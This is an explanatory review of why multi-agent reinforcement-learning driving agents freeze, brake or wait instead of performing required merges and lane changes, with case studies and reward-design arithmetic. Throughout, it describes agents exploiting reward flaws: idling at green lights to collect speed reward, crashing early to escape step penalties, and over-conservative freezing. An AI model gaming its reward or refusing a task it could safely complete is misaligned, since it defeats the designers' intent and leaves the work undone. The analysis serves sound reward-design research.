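# Degenerate cooperation in multi-agent driving: why learning agents slow down instead of performing a required manoeuvre, and how reward design can prevent it

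## Driving agents, rewards and the manoeuvres they must perform

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, using numerical rewards for what it does. Researchers use it to teach simulated cars to drive, often many at once in the same traffic. Suppose one car is in the left lane of a motorway and must reach the right lane before an exit 400 metres ahead. A second car is level with it. Changing lanes now would risk a crash, which carries a heavy penalty, so the first car brakes. The second car, trained with the same penalty, brakes too. They creep along side by side until the simulation stops, avoiding a crash but leaving the first car short of its exit.

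Degenerate cooperation is a joint behaviour in which agents avoid harming one another by leaving the task undone, even though a safe way to do it exists.

### Policies, returns and discounting

An agent is the program that drives a car. At each step it observes the traffic, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. *CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026), a method for training cars to merge from a ramp, uses a typical setup. Each car observes its own position and speed and those of the nearest vehicles within 150 metres, up to a maximum of four. It has five actions: change lane left, change lane right, accelerate, decelerate or hold speed. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights.

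Training aims at the largest return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode (one run of the simulation from start to finish). A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks the later rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The effect of discounting depends on the number of decisions between an action and its reward. In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016), the cars decided ten times a second. A car at 16 metres per second needs about 25 seconds to cover the 300-metre approach and 100-metre merging area, so an episode ran to roughly 250 steps. If γ were 0.99, a reward of 1 at the end of such an episode would be worth about 0.08 at the start; at 0.999 it would be worth about 0.78. The reward for changing lanes is discounted over many steps because it arrives late, while the penalty for a crash in the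 next second counts almost in full.

### Several cars learning at once

When many cars learn together, each one faces traffic whose habits keep changing, because the other cars are learning too. The usual model for this is a Markov game. Yan and Liu (2026), in *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, set one up for a highway merge. It consists of

- a set of agents, and for each agent a set of actions (here acceleration and steering);
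- a set of states, each giving the position, speed and heading of every car;
- the probability of each next state, given the present state and everybody's actions;
- a reward function for each agent, a discount factor, and a distribution of starting states.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and actions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that human road users fit this assumption, and they derive a learning rule that does not require it.

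Car i's reward is a function rᵢ(s, a₁, …, a_N) of the state and of all N cars' actions. Its return therefore depends partly on the other cars, because the gap it needs opens only if one of them makes room. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no single car can raise its own expected return by changing its policy while the rest keep theirs. Such a set is stable, but depending on the rewards, the traffic it produces may flow or stand still.

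Designers can give each car an individual reward, computed from its own driving, or give all the cars a single team reward, computed from the group's results. Teng and colleagues define the team reward as the sum of the rewards of all the cars the system controls, and the goal is to maximise the discounted total. Yan and Liu object that a shared objective may not suit real roads, where different people operate the vehicles and each vehicle has its own objective.

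### What the reward usually contains

Most driving rewards add up several terms. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort the terms in published work into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, and describe the common practice of giving each a weight. With one typical term from each group, the reward at a single step is

r = w₁ · r_collision + w₂ · r_speed + w₃ · r_comfort + w₄ · r_lane

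The collision term is negative when the car crashes and zero otherwise. The speed term rewards the car for moving, and in Teng and colleagues' version it rises from 0 at the minimum speed to 1 at the maximum. The comfort term, which many designers leave out, penalises harsh acceleration and jerky driving. The lane term rewards the car for staying in its lane.

None of these four terms depends directly on whether the car takes its exit. A speed reward encourages a car to move, but the car receives the same reward for driving past the exit as for driving up to it. Some designers add a term for the manoeuvre itself. Teng and colleagues use no comfort or lane term, but they reward keeping a proper distance from the car in front and penalise late merging. The late-merging penalty applies only to ramp cars that have not yet merged and reaches its full size at the end of the ramp.

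The weights determine which of these considerations prevails when they conflict, and Abouelazm and colleagues find no intuitive guidelines for setting them. They also observe that safety and progress conflict as soon as a car sets off, since leaving a standstill raises its risk. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that if the expected penalty for crashes is negligible, a car learning to overtake may learn a reckless policy that completes more overtakes rather than a defensive one that leaves some unfinished.

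### Lane change, ramp merge, double merge

A required manoeuvre is a lane change, merge or crossing that a car must complete to reach its goal. The simplest is the lane change, in which the car has to judge whether there is room in the target lane and how small a gap it will accept. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) treats overtaking as a sequence of such moves, in which the car pulls out to the passing lane, passes the slower vehicle and moves back. Giving up an overtake delays the car a little, but a car that gives up the lane change before its exit cannot reach its goal by that route.

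In a ramp merge, the car joins a main road from a slip road. *Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes the task as finding a gap between two vehicles on the main road. The car has a limited length of road in which to do this. *Decision-Making under On-Ramp merge Scenarios by Distributional Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2021) counts a merge as successful only if the car enters the main road, pointing nearly straight along it, before the acceleration lane ends.

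The double merge is harder. Two streams of traffic enter a shared stretch of road from the left and the right, which then splits again. Cars from the left heading for the right-hand branch must cross the path of cars from the right heading for the left-hand one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues demonstrated their system on this scenario, telling each car which side it needed 300 metres before the merging area. A car that does not merge in time ends up on the wrong side. *SMARTS* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2020), which presents a traffic simulator for multi-agent learning, describes the other possibility, in which the car waits somewhere before the split until a usable gap appears.

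In the smallest version of the problem, described in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018), an autonomous car and a human-driven car start side by side in adjacent lanes and must swap lanes within a limited length of road. Both can cross if one slows and the other goes ahead. But if both slow by the same amount, they remain side by side and still block each other.

### Three tests for degenerate cooperation

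A group of cars shows degenerate cooperation if the cars seldom collide, they seldom complete the required manoeuvre, and some joint policy available to them would complete it safely in the same traffic and the same time.

Sensible yielding does not meet all three tests. A ramp car that lets a lorry pass and merges behind it has still completed its manoeuvre. In Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' system, giving way to another vehicle means reaching the point where the two paths cross at least half a second after it, and a delay of that size does not prevent a merge. A car that stops at the end of a ramp because human drivers have left no gap on the main road is not behaving degenerately either, since no policy would have merged it safely. Two learning cars do meet the tests if they wait for each other until the episode ends when either could have gone first.

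The test of availability must apply to the joint policy. In a standoff, where each car waits for the other, it may be dangerous for either car to move over alone. The safe solution requires both cars to change at once, with one going and the other making room. When some drivers are human, only the cars under the system's control can change their policies, so the test must treat the human drivers' policies as fixed.

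This is also the hardest test to apply. One policy that completes the manoeuvre safely from the same starting positions is enough to pass it, whether it comes from a planner, a human driver or a different training run. Failing to find such a policy proves little, because the search may have been poor. There is also no agreed threshold for how few crashes or completions count as "seldom".

### Why the collision rate hides the failure

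Any measure that counts only crashes will rank a group of cars that never move above a group that nearly always arrives but occasionally crashes. More detailed measures of danger can have the same defect. Teng and colleagues compute a safety cost from collisions and from time-to-collision, the time two vehicles would take to meet at their current speeds, but they count time-to-collision only while the vehicles are getting closer. Two stationary cars, one behind the other, therefore have a safety cost of zero.

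The remedy is to report the completion rate as well, which is the share of agents that finish their assigned route before the episode ends. Zhou and colleagues calculate the collision and completion rates by dividing the number of collisions and the number of completed missions by the number of episodes. They point out that the two rates need not add up to 1, because an agent may run out of time, and replays confirmed this for one of their algorithms. If each run has one car and stops when it crashes, arrives or runs out of time, a collision rate of 2 per cent and a completion rate of 60 per cent mean that the car ran out of time in 38 per cent of runs. These are the runs to check for degenerate cooperation, though they will also include cars that had no safe way through.

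*CoopDistill* (2026) compares several methods of controlling cooperating cars at an intersection, a roundabout and a merge. One of them, labelled PG, records no collisions, but its completion rate in the roundabout falls as more of the vehicles come under cooperative control. The paper's own method also records no collisions and keeps completion high in the roundabout, which is good evidence that a safe way through existed. The completion figures don't show whether the PG cars queued at the entrance or circled past their exits. Someone would have to watch the runs to tell.

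### Related terms

"Degenerate cooperation" is not a standard term. The most general of the related terms is "over-conservative policy", meaning one that gives up more progress than safety requires. It is broader than degenerate cooperation, since it also covers a single timid car among human drivers and a car that arrives late. Yan and Liu warn that training one car as though the others did not respond to it can produce an over-conservative policy. Zhou and colleagues report the problem on real roads, where autonomous cars tend to slow down and wait in complicated situations. In 57 per cent of autonomous-car crashes in California in 2018, they write, another vehicle hit the autonomous car from behind, and in 29 per cent another vehicle sideswiped it. They blame the autonomous cars' caution, which is plausible, but the percentages do not establish this without a comparison with human-driven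 cars in similar traffic.

The freezing robot problem comes from research on robots that move through crowds. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) defines it as a robot stopping or making needless manoeuvres because its surroundings have become so complex that its planner classifies every forward path as unsafe. He calls this behaviour suboptimal because a feasible path typically exists, which is close to the test of availability above.

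Trautman argues that a robot can freeze because its planner leaves out people's willingness to make room. Better prediction of each person is not enough, since even a robot that knew every individual's path in advance could freeze in front of people walking shoulder to shoulder. He tested the idea in 488 runs in a university dining hall. A planner that modelled this mutual avoidance did about as well as human operators steering the robot remotely, at densities near one person per square metre. A planner without such a model behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

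Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024), in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch*, argue that the usual definition of freezing is too narrow, because performance can fall well before a robot stops. They cite one study in which performance had already worsened threefold at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which literal freezing began only at 0.55. Their wider definition includes overcautious movement, such as an autonomous car creeping across an intersection. Under both definitions, the problem is a flaw in one robot's model of the people around it. Degenerate cooperation can occur without such a flaw, because each car may correctly predict that the other will wait.

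A lazy agent is a member of a learning team that contributes little because it receives the shared reward even when its teammates do the work. The term usually describes one idle agent whose teammates are still doing the task, whereas in a standoff between two cars, neither car does it.

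## Recorded cases of braking and waiting in place of the manoeuvre

Learning cars that brake or wait instead of performing the manoeuvre are reported mostly in papers about other subjects, such as a merging controller, a traffic simulator or a model of human drivers. Their authors noticed the behaviour incidentally and seldom collected all the figures that the three tests need.

### Constant braking at a motorway ramp

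Schester and Ortiz (2024), in *A Systematic Study of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained cars to join a motorway from a ramp that tapers directly into the traffic lane. The policy controls only the car's acceleration, choosing a value between −5 and 4 metres per second squared ten times a second, and the car has to reach the merge point when there is room for it.

Their busiest scene has two cars on the ramp and at least two in the traffic lane. One neural network controls both ramp cars and learns from the experience of both. Each traffic car is randomly assigned a policy for the episode: it holds a constant speed, accelerates and brakes at random, or reacts to the cars around it. A second network controls the reacting cars, about a third of the traffic, and learns at the same time as the first.

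The reward for a ramp car consists of

- 1,000 for a successful merge;
- −100,000 for a collision that the car causes;
- −1,000,000 for a collision that it does not cause;
- at every step, a cost equal to the size of the acceleration or braking.

The crash penalties are large because Schester and Ortiz want as few collisions as possible. They do not explain why the penalty is ten times as large for a blameless car as for the one at fault. The last item penalises braking, by 5 per step at full braking. Episodes in a simpler three-car version of the scene lasted about 50 steps. Before discounting, a car that braked fully throughout such an episode would lose about 250, a quarter of the reward for a merge, while a car that held its speed would lose nothing.

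Training on the full scene ran for 10 million episodes, with a test every 25,000. The average reward rose unevenly and peaked between 4.2 and 4.5 million episodes. The best network, tested at 4.325 million episodes, had 4,389 collisions across all test runs. Performance then declined, and after about 7 million episodes the networks settled on one extreme acceleration regardless of the traffic.

Schester and Ortiz describe that extreme in their text as either full braking or full acceleration, but the caption to their training graph gives it as −5 metres per second squared for both the merging cars and the traffic cars. The difference matters because a car stuck at full acceleration has the opposite fault to one stuck at full braking. Early in the three-car training, the network did choose nothing but full acceleration.

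Schester and Ortiz call the result a local minimum, meaning a setting of the network's weights that small adjustments cannot improve although a better setting exists elsewhere. They call it this because, they say, ideal merging requires both speeding up and slowing down. The network from 4.325 million episodes confirms that better weights existed, but not why training failed to return to them. More tuning of the network or the training settings might have shown why, but they did little.

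Of the three tests, this case best meets the one for availability, because a safe merge was possible on the longer ramps, at least when traffic held its speed or accelerated at random. In such traffic, the best network avoided collisions on ramps of 60 to 100 metres from all but one combination of starting positions, which was on the longest ramp. On ramps of 10 or 20 metres, it crashed every time it started almost level with a traffic car, but by the paper's calculation, even an ideal controller would crash from most of those positions.

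The other two tests are harder to apply, because Schester and Ortiz give neither a completion rate nor a collision rate for the networks that had settled. Constant braking would slow the ramp cars, and on a long enough ramp it would stop them before the merge point. It is doubtful that they were even safe. A missed merge loses a reward of 1,000 and full braking brings a penalty of a few hundred, but a single crash brings a penalty of 100,000 or more, so any large fall in the average reward must come from crashes. Late in training on the three-car scene, collisions also increased as the bias towards braking grew. A car that brakes hard regardless of the traffic behind it risks being hit from behind.

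The study is good evidence that cars trained together can learn to brake regardless of the traffic, but much weaker evidence that they do so because braking keeps them out of one another's way.

### Unfinished runs in the SMARTS benchmark

Zhou and colleagues tested their SMARTS simulator with seven learning algorithms on three roads. On the two-way road, cars start in opposite lanes and drive straight to the other end. The second road is the double merge, and the third is an intersection without traffic lights to protect turning cars. All seven algorithms used the same observations, reward and actions, and the four actions were to keep to the lane, slow down, turn left and turn right. The results are averages over ten episodes. Without background traffic, the collision rate and completion rate were:

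| Algorithm | Intersection | Two-way road | Double merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.1 / 0.07 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| DQN | 0.83 / 0.20 | 0 / 0.97 | 0.77 / 0.23 |
| Networked Fitted-Q | 0.4 / 0.23 | 0 / 0.3 | 0.7 / 0.25 |
| MF-AC | 0.54 / 0.4 | 0 / 0.8 | 0.6 / 0.4 |
| CommNet | 0.3 / 0.7 | 0 / 0.96 | 0.46 / 0.45 |
| MAAC | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0.42 / 0.58 |
| MADDPG | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0.1 / 0.9 |

At the intersection, each car learned independently with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. A striking 83 per cent of these cars neither crashed nor arrived, if each car is counted at most once. MAAC and MADDPG, which let the cars pool information during training, brought every car through the same intersection without a collision. On these figures alone, the PPO cars pass all three tests, provided that a collision rate of 0.1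 counts as "seldom".

But the figures do not show what the cars were doing. They may have waited for one another at the mouth of the junction, or they may equally have driven off the road or taken the wrong exit. The only case in which Zhou and colleagues used replays to confirm that cars had run out of time was CommNet on the two-way road, where 4 per cent of missions went unfinished. Nobody has published a replay of the PPO cars at the intersection, so the cause of their failure is unknown.

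PPO's completion rate of 0.07 at the intersection may also be unreliable. When the simulator added random background traffic, the rate rose to 0.45, and the collision rate rose from 0.1 to 0.5. Zhou and colleagues write that all the algorithms score higher without background traffic, but this completion rate contradicts that. Background cars might conceivably have broken up a standoff, but an unlucky training run or an error in the table could also explain the result. An error is possible because the paper gives two different pairs of figures for CommNet in the double merge (the pair above, and 0.7 and 0.25).

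Results from the double merge suggest that cars trained with PPO are not generally reluctant to manoeuvre. With the same reward and actions as at the intersection, all the cars got across without a collision, and even with background traffic they completed 98 per cent of their missions. The problem at the intersection was therefore not caused by the reward or the algorithm alone.

Networked Fitted-Q shows this pattern even more clearly on the two-way road, with no collisions and a completion rate of 0.3, where three other algorithms reached 1. The cars failed to make progress, but they only had to drive straight on, so there was no required manoeuvre to avoid.

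### Drivers stuck on a ramp during training

In *Act to Reason*, Köprülü and Yıldız (2021) set out to model human drivers realistically. They trained their models on a simulated merge based on recordings of Interstate 80 near San Francisco. The merging area was 145 metres long, and a driver who reached the end without merging hit a barrier.

Training proceeded in stages, following a theory of human reasoning called level-k. A level-0 driver follows fixed rules. A level-1 driver learns the best response to traffic made up of level-0 drivers, a level-2 driver learns the best response to level-1 drivers, and so on. Only one driver learns at a time, while the others' policies stay fixed. Training lasted about 6,000 episodes, with four cars on the road for the first 200 and a number varying between 4 and 28 after that.

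The reward had six weighted terms. Four dealt with collisions, the distance to the car in front, speed, and harsh acceleration or braking. The other two directly penalised waiting, one for every half-second step the driver spent on the ramp and one for unnecessary stops.

Learning drivers still got stuck. When the traffic slowed or stopped, so did the learning driver, and it could then stay on the ramp or remain stationary after the other cars had moved off. The two penalties accumulated and the average reward dropped suddenly. Köprülü and Yıldız point to such drops around episodes 200 and 900 for the level-1 driver and around episode 900 for the level-3 driver. The level-2 driver's drop came as the road grew more crowded. The level-1 driver's first drop coincides with the end of the four-car stage, which fits their explanation that congestion set off the problem.

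All the drivers recovered. Köprülü and Yıldız credit the randomness in the learning driver's choices, which occasionally made it try an action it rated poorly, such as merging, and find that it was rewarded. They did not test this explanation by training a driver with less randomness. It is plausible, though, and suggests one way these drivers may have differed from the constantly braking cars in Schester and Ortiz's study. In Schester and Ortiz's best three-car run, the random noise added to each action was multiplied by 0.999995 at every step, which would leave less than 1 per cent of it after a million steps, or about 20,000 episodes. If they kept that setting for the full scene, effectively no noise was left after 7 million episodes to make the cars try anything other than braking.

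Recovery also shows that a safe merge was available. Köprülü and Yıldız set no time limit, so a test episode ended only when the driver reached the end of the road or crashed. The fully trained level-1 driver crashed in 1.5 per cent of episodes among level-0 drivers, so it must have reached the end in the other 98.5 per cent. Some of those episodes began on the main road, but a driver that began on the ramp could get there only by merging.

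The paper describes merge completion only in words, without counting stuck episodes, and does not report collisions for the periods when drivers were stuck. A larger limitation is that the surrounding cars were not learning. One driver became too cautious among cars whose behaviour was fixed, and in the level-1 stage those cars followed simple rules. This is the clearest record of a driver waiting instead of making a required merge, but it does not show several learners arriving at that behaviour together.

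### Freezing in self-play

In self-play, copies or variants of the learning policy also drive the other cars, so any habit the policy acquires spreads at once to every car. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) used self-play to train up to 64 cars per scene, on nine-second scenes from recorded traffic. A car received a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and a penalty of 0.75 each time it hit another car or left the road. Collisions did not remove it from the scene, so it could receive several penalties in one run.

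Cornelisse and colleagues warn in an appendix that this arrangement can make cars freeze, because the cars learn to stay on the road but do not head for their goals. They attribute this to early training, when a car driving at random meets penalties far more often than it reaches its goal. They do not report how often the freezing happened or how long it lasted, so the warning is based only on practical experience.

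Their finished policy did not freeze. In 10,000 scenes not used in training, 99.81 per cent of cars reached their goals, and only 0.14 per cent failed to arrive despite staying on the road and not crashing. When time was short, the cars tended to squeeze past others and collide rather than wait.

The completion figures can hide frozen cars, because many cars in the recordings start right beside their goals and only have to stay where they are. A policy that never moved would succeed with all of these cars. Leaving them out lowers the completion rate on the training scenes from 99.84 to 99.40 per cent. The drop is small because the policy drives well, but it could be large for a frozen policy.

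A low completion rate in self-play is easy to misread. In *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation*, Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues (2026) retrained the method of Cornelisse and colleagues for motorways as a baseline. They tested it on 512 recorded ten-second scenes from German motorways, each with at least one lane change, and 35.3 per cent of the cars reached their goals. With Qiu and colleagues' own method, 96.8 per cent reached their goals in the same scenes, with few collisions, so safe ways of getting there existed.

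The baseline's cars hit other vehicles at a rate of 19.5 per cent and the edge of the road at a rate of 24.7 per cent, so they were not holding back to stay safe. Even if no car had both kinds of collision and no car that crashed reached its goal, at least a fifth of the cars neither crashed nor arrived. Some of these may have waited for a gap that never came. Others may have missed the lane change without waiting, by driving past their goals at speed in the wrong lane. The published rates do not separate the two.

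Standoffs are less often observed directly. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes a self-play car that pulls out to pass another vehicle and meets an oncoming car from the simulator. Both cars brake, and neither makes way. Such standoffs were one of two causes of blocking, which affected the self-play cars in 17 per cent of scenarios.

### Standing still without a second learner

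A car in multi-agent training may stay still for reasons unrelated to the other cars. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained one car at a time in a simulated city with scripted traffic. Theirs is the most carefully measured case of a car that learned not to drive. They did five training runs per experiment and evaluated each run three times, on 36 routes of one to two kilometres.

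The first experiments used the reward from Roach, an earlier driving system. This reward adds terms for speed, position on the road and direction, and hand-written rules determine the desired value of each. The mini-batch size is the number of samples the algorithm averages over for each adjustment of the network. When it increased from 256 to 1,024, the cars' average driving score fell from 34 to 2. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each infraction.

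Jaeger and colleagues found that the cars trained with larger mini-batches had learned not to drive on many of the routes. A car standing correctly in its lane received good rewards for position and direction and lost only the reward for speed. By the end of training, the cars had begun to accelerate but could not yet steer. When the researchers replaced Roach's reward with one that came mainly from completing the route, and kept the mini-batches at 1,024 samples, the score rose to 38. The same algorithm could therefore learn to drive the routes with the same amount of training, although a score of 38 still allows for many unfinished routes and infractions.

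Unlike in the multi-agent cases, the researchers in this comparison changed one thing at a time, repeated the training and looked at how the cars behaved. This is not degenerate cooperation, because there was only one learner and its caution was not a response to another learner's. But it shows that a car can learn to be cautious without other learners, so a study of several learning cars has to rule out that explanation before attributing their caution to interaction. The most direct check is to train one car alone, with the same reward and settings, and see whether it moves.

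Even with the smaller mini-batches, some cars trained with Roach's reward stopped correctly at red traffic lights but stayed there after the lights turned green. The desired speed at a red light is zero, so a stationary car receives the full reward for speed, and the simulator's lights are red for much longer than they are green. A car that waited through the short green phase was soon at a red light again. In many training runs this behaviour eventually disappeared, but Jaeger and colleagues found that the fully trained cars still slowed down as they approached a green light, apparently to reach it when it was red.

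## When the reward makes waiting the best choice

Jaeger and colleagues saw cars sit through green lights and receive the speed reward in full for most of that time. A car may stay put because training went wrong or because waiting earns more reward than driving. Comparing the expected returns of waiting and driving shows which explanation is possible.

### The break-even risk

Take one car and hold the behaviour of all the others fixed. If the car attempts its merge, it either crashes, with probability p, and loses C, or completes the merge and gains B. If it waits, its return is W. Attempting pays only if

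(1 − p)B − pC > W

which rearranges to

p < (B − W) / (B + C)

The right-hand side is the break-even risk. If the car's chance of crashing is higher than this, waiting has the higher expected return, so an algorithm that learns to wait is maximizing the reward correctly.

In Schester and Ortiz's reward for joining a motorway, B was 1,000 and C was 100,000 for a crash that the car caused. If W is 0, the break-even risk is 1,000/101,000, or about 0.99 per cent. For a crash that the car did not cause, C was 1,000,000, which lowers the break-even risk to about 0.1 per cent. A car that crashed in 2 per cent of its merges would therefore earn more reward on average by never merging.

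W = 0 is an illustrative assumption. The reward also penalised braking, and a car that braked fully for 50 steps would lose about 250. With W = −250, the break-even risk for a crash the car caused rises to 1.24 per cent.

The formula also holds only if every attempt ends in a merge or a crash. If the car safely abandons a fraction a of its attempts and then receives W, the break-even risk is multiplied by 1 − a.

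Only the ratios between B, C and W matter, so doubling every reward does not change the best choice. But some training software clips large rewards to a fixed range, which alters the ratios. Knox warns about this in the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, giving the example of a penalty of 1,000,000 for a collision and a reward of 1 for arriving. If the software clips both to between −1 and 1, they become equal in size and the break-even risk rises from one in a million to 50 per cent.

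### What waiting is worth

W is the sum of everything a waiting car collects until its episode ends, and designers seldom write it down. Some reward terms make W positive. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists one from published work, a small bonus for every step without a collision. A stationary car that nobody hits collects this bonus at every step. If completing the merge ends the episode, a car that merges early gives up the bonuses it could have collected by waiting.

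This is an instance of a general rule in Knox's lecture. Adding the same constant to the reward at every step leaves the best policies unchanged only if all possible runs from a given state have the same length. Runs in driving tasks usually differ in length because arriving or crashing ends them. A positive constant therefore favours long runs, and a negative one favours short runs.

Other reward designs penalise standing still. *SceneFactory* (2026), which presents a simulator for training many cars at once, subtracts 0.05 for every step a car spends below 1 metre per second, and 6 for a collision. An episode lasts at most 50 seconds, or 1,500 steps. Counting only these two of the reward's ten terms, a car that never moves in a full-length episode loses 75, far more than the 6 it would lose by crashing.

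Discounting can reverse that comparison. For a constant reward w at each of T steps, the discounted total is

W = w(1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.999, the discounted penalty for the 1,500 idle steps totals about 39. With γ = 0.99, it totals only 5, which is less than the penalty of 6 for an immediate crash. The same idle penalty therefore makes waiting worse than crashing only at the higher discount factor.

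Discounting also lowers the break-even risk when the completion reward arrives late. If the 1,000 for merging arrives after 250 steps and any crash happens at once, the reward is worth only about 81 at the start with γ = 0.99. With C = 100,000 and W = 0, the break-even risk then falls from 0.99 per cent to 0.08 per cent. Knox suggests calculating how many seconds a reward takes to lose 90 per cent of its value. For a car that decides ten times a second, this takes 2.2 seconds with γ = 0.9, 23 seconds with γ = 0.99 and nearly four minutes with γ = 0.999.

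A time limit caps how much reward an agent can lose by waiting, if the algorithm treats the limit as a real ending. Many algorithms learn by bootstrapping, which means adding an estimate of future rewards to the rewards already received. At a real ending, such as a crash, that estimate should be zero. If the simulator stops the run only to save computing time, Knox advises keeping the estimate.

The choice affects what an agent learns. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) tested it in a small grid world with two goals. When the algorithm kept the estimate at the time limit, the agent learned to always head for the more rewarding goal, which is the best policy when time is unlimited. If the algorithm instead treats the limit as an ending, the agent's task is to find the best policy for the time available.

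The difference can be large for a waiting car. With the earlier idle penalty of 0.05 and γ = 0.999, a car with 100 steps left would lose about 4.8 by waiting until the limit if the algorithm treats the limit as a real ending, but about 50 if it assumes the waiting would continue forever. If the limit is treated as a real ending and the car can tell how much time is left, the total penalty for waiting shrinks as the deadline approaches.

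What happens after a crash matters just as much. If a crash ends the run, the car loses all its later rewards on top of the penalty. In the self-play training of Sisask and colleagues, each car has a random collision weight between 0 and 1, and the penalty for hitting another vehicle is that weight times 1 + 0.1v, where v is the speed in metres per second. A crash ends the car's run only if the weight is at least 0.5. At 10 metres per second, a car with a weight of 0.49 loses 0.98 and drives on. A car with a weight of 0.5 loses 1 and every later waypoint reward, each worth 0.25. The penalties are almost the same, but the second car has much more reason to avoid a crash if many waypoints lie ahead.

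In the self-play training of Cornelisse and colleagues, a collision subtracts 0.75 from a car's reward but does not end the run. A car that hits one vehicle and still earns 1 for reaching its goal therefore ends with 0.25, more than a car that never moves. If a car always reaches its goal, driving is better than standing still as long as it averages fewer than 1.33 collisions or departures from the road per run. A beginner hardly ever reaches its goal, so it rarely earns the reward that would offset these penalties, which fits Cornelisse and colleagues' warning that cars can freeze early in training.

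*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) takes an intermediate approach by halting an offending car where it is. The car can make no further progress and becomes an obstacle that raises the risk for the cars around it.

### When crashing pays better than waiting

A penalty meant to rule out waiting can be too large. If W is below −C and a crash ends the episode, crashing immediately gives the agent a higher return than waiting.

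The driving-project documentation *reward redesign* describes an extreme case. No component of the reward is ever positive, and a car loses about 0.5 per step in episodes of 5,000 steps. The collision penalty is only 1, while a car that crashes at step 100 avoids about 2,450 in further losses. According to the documentation, this is why the agent learns to collide early. The incentive remains under discounting, since the avoided losses are still worth about 50 at γ = 0.99. The documentation concludes that no fixed collision penalty is a robust solution. One difficulty is that the loss a crash avoids depends on how much of the episode remains.

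Milder flaws in a reward are easy to overlook. In *From Imitation to Exploration* (2024), a car that takes too long to make progress receives a penalty of 10, while a car that crashes receives a penalty of 1 plus its speed in metres per second. Both events end the episode. On these two terms alone, any crash below 9 metres per second (about 32 kilometres an hour) carries a smaller penalty than a timeout, so a car about to time out would do better by hitting the vehicle in front at low speed.

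A similar failure has occurred outside driving. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) trained a robot arm to move around pillars, with a constant penalty for every step. In preliminary runs a collision ended the episode, and the policy trained without the paper's added safety term collapsed to a 100 per cent collision rate. Colliding early would have spared the arm further step penalties, which would explain the collapse, though the preliminary runs did not isolate this as the cause. The final experiments let the arm pass through the pillars and penalised every step spent inside one.

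To avoid both errors, waiting must be worse than an attempt at the car's current level of skill but better than a certain crash:

−C < W < (1 − p)B − pC

If B = 1,000, C = 100,000 and a beginner crashes in 5 per cent of its attempts, an attempt is worth −4,050 on average. The penalty for waiting must therefore be more than 4,050 and less than 100,000. Schester and Ortiz's penalty of about 250 for braking is much too small for such a beginner. The range is wide because C is large. If C were 10 and B were 1, the penalty for waiting would have to be between 0 and 10 at a crash risk of 9.1 per cent, and between 4.5 and 10 at a risk of 50 per cent.

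### Comparing a crash, a parked car and an arrival

*Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) turns this kind of reasoning into a test that anyone can apply to a reward before training. The test compares three imaginary drives: the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, it stays parked, or it arrives safely. Nearly everyone would rank arriving best, staying parked second and crashing worst, so the returns should follow the same order.

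If they do, the next step is to find the risk at which parking and driving have the same expected return:

tolerated crash risk = (G_arrive − G_parked) / (G_arrive − G_crash)

Here G is the return of each drive. This is the break-even risk from above with B = G_arrive, C = −G_crash and W = G_parked. A designer then compares the break-even risk with the risk that people would accept. In an example from Knox's lecture, arriving is worth 10, parking 0 and crashing −50. A car that crashes on one trip in ten has an expected return of 4, so it ranks above a parked car under this reward, though few people would agree with that ranking.

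Knox and colleagues examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them in detail, mostly with help from the people who wrote them. They applied the test to nine of the ten, because a collision appears to be impossible in the remaining task. The returns are without discounting and rest on assumptions about route lengths and speeds:

| Task and main reward terms | Crash halfway | Parked | Arrival |
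|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded street, penalties only | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Intersection, reward for arriving | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Roundabout, speed | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City, progress along the route | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City, speed and distance from other cars | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| City, speed with heavy lane penalties | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| City, matching a set speed | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
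| Motorway, speed and overtaking | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Racing game, speed | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

The first figure in the table, −2,342, is a correction. The paper gives −515.71, which leaves out the speed-dependent part of the penalty, but its final result for this reward matches the corrected figure.

In seven of the nine cases, crashing gives a higher return than staying parked, usually because the car collects rewards for speed or progress until it crashes. In the roundabout, driving half the route yields 625 in speed rewards, and the collision penalty is 10.

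Only the crowded street and the intersection have the three drives in the right order, with tolerated crash risks of 3.8 and 16.5 per cent respectively. Knox and colleagues convert these risks into distances by counting a trip that ends in a crash as half a route. This gives one collision per 1.02 kilometres on the crowded street and one per 0.11 kilometres at the intersection.

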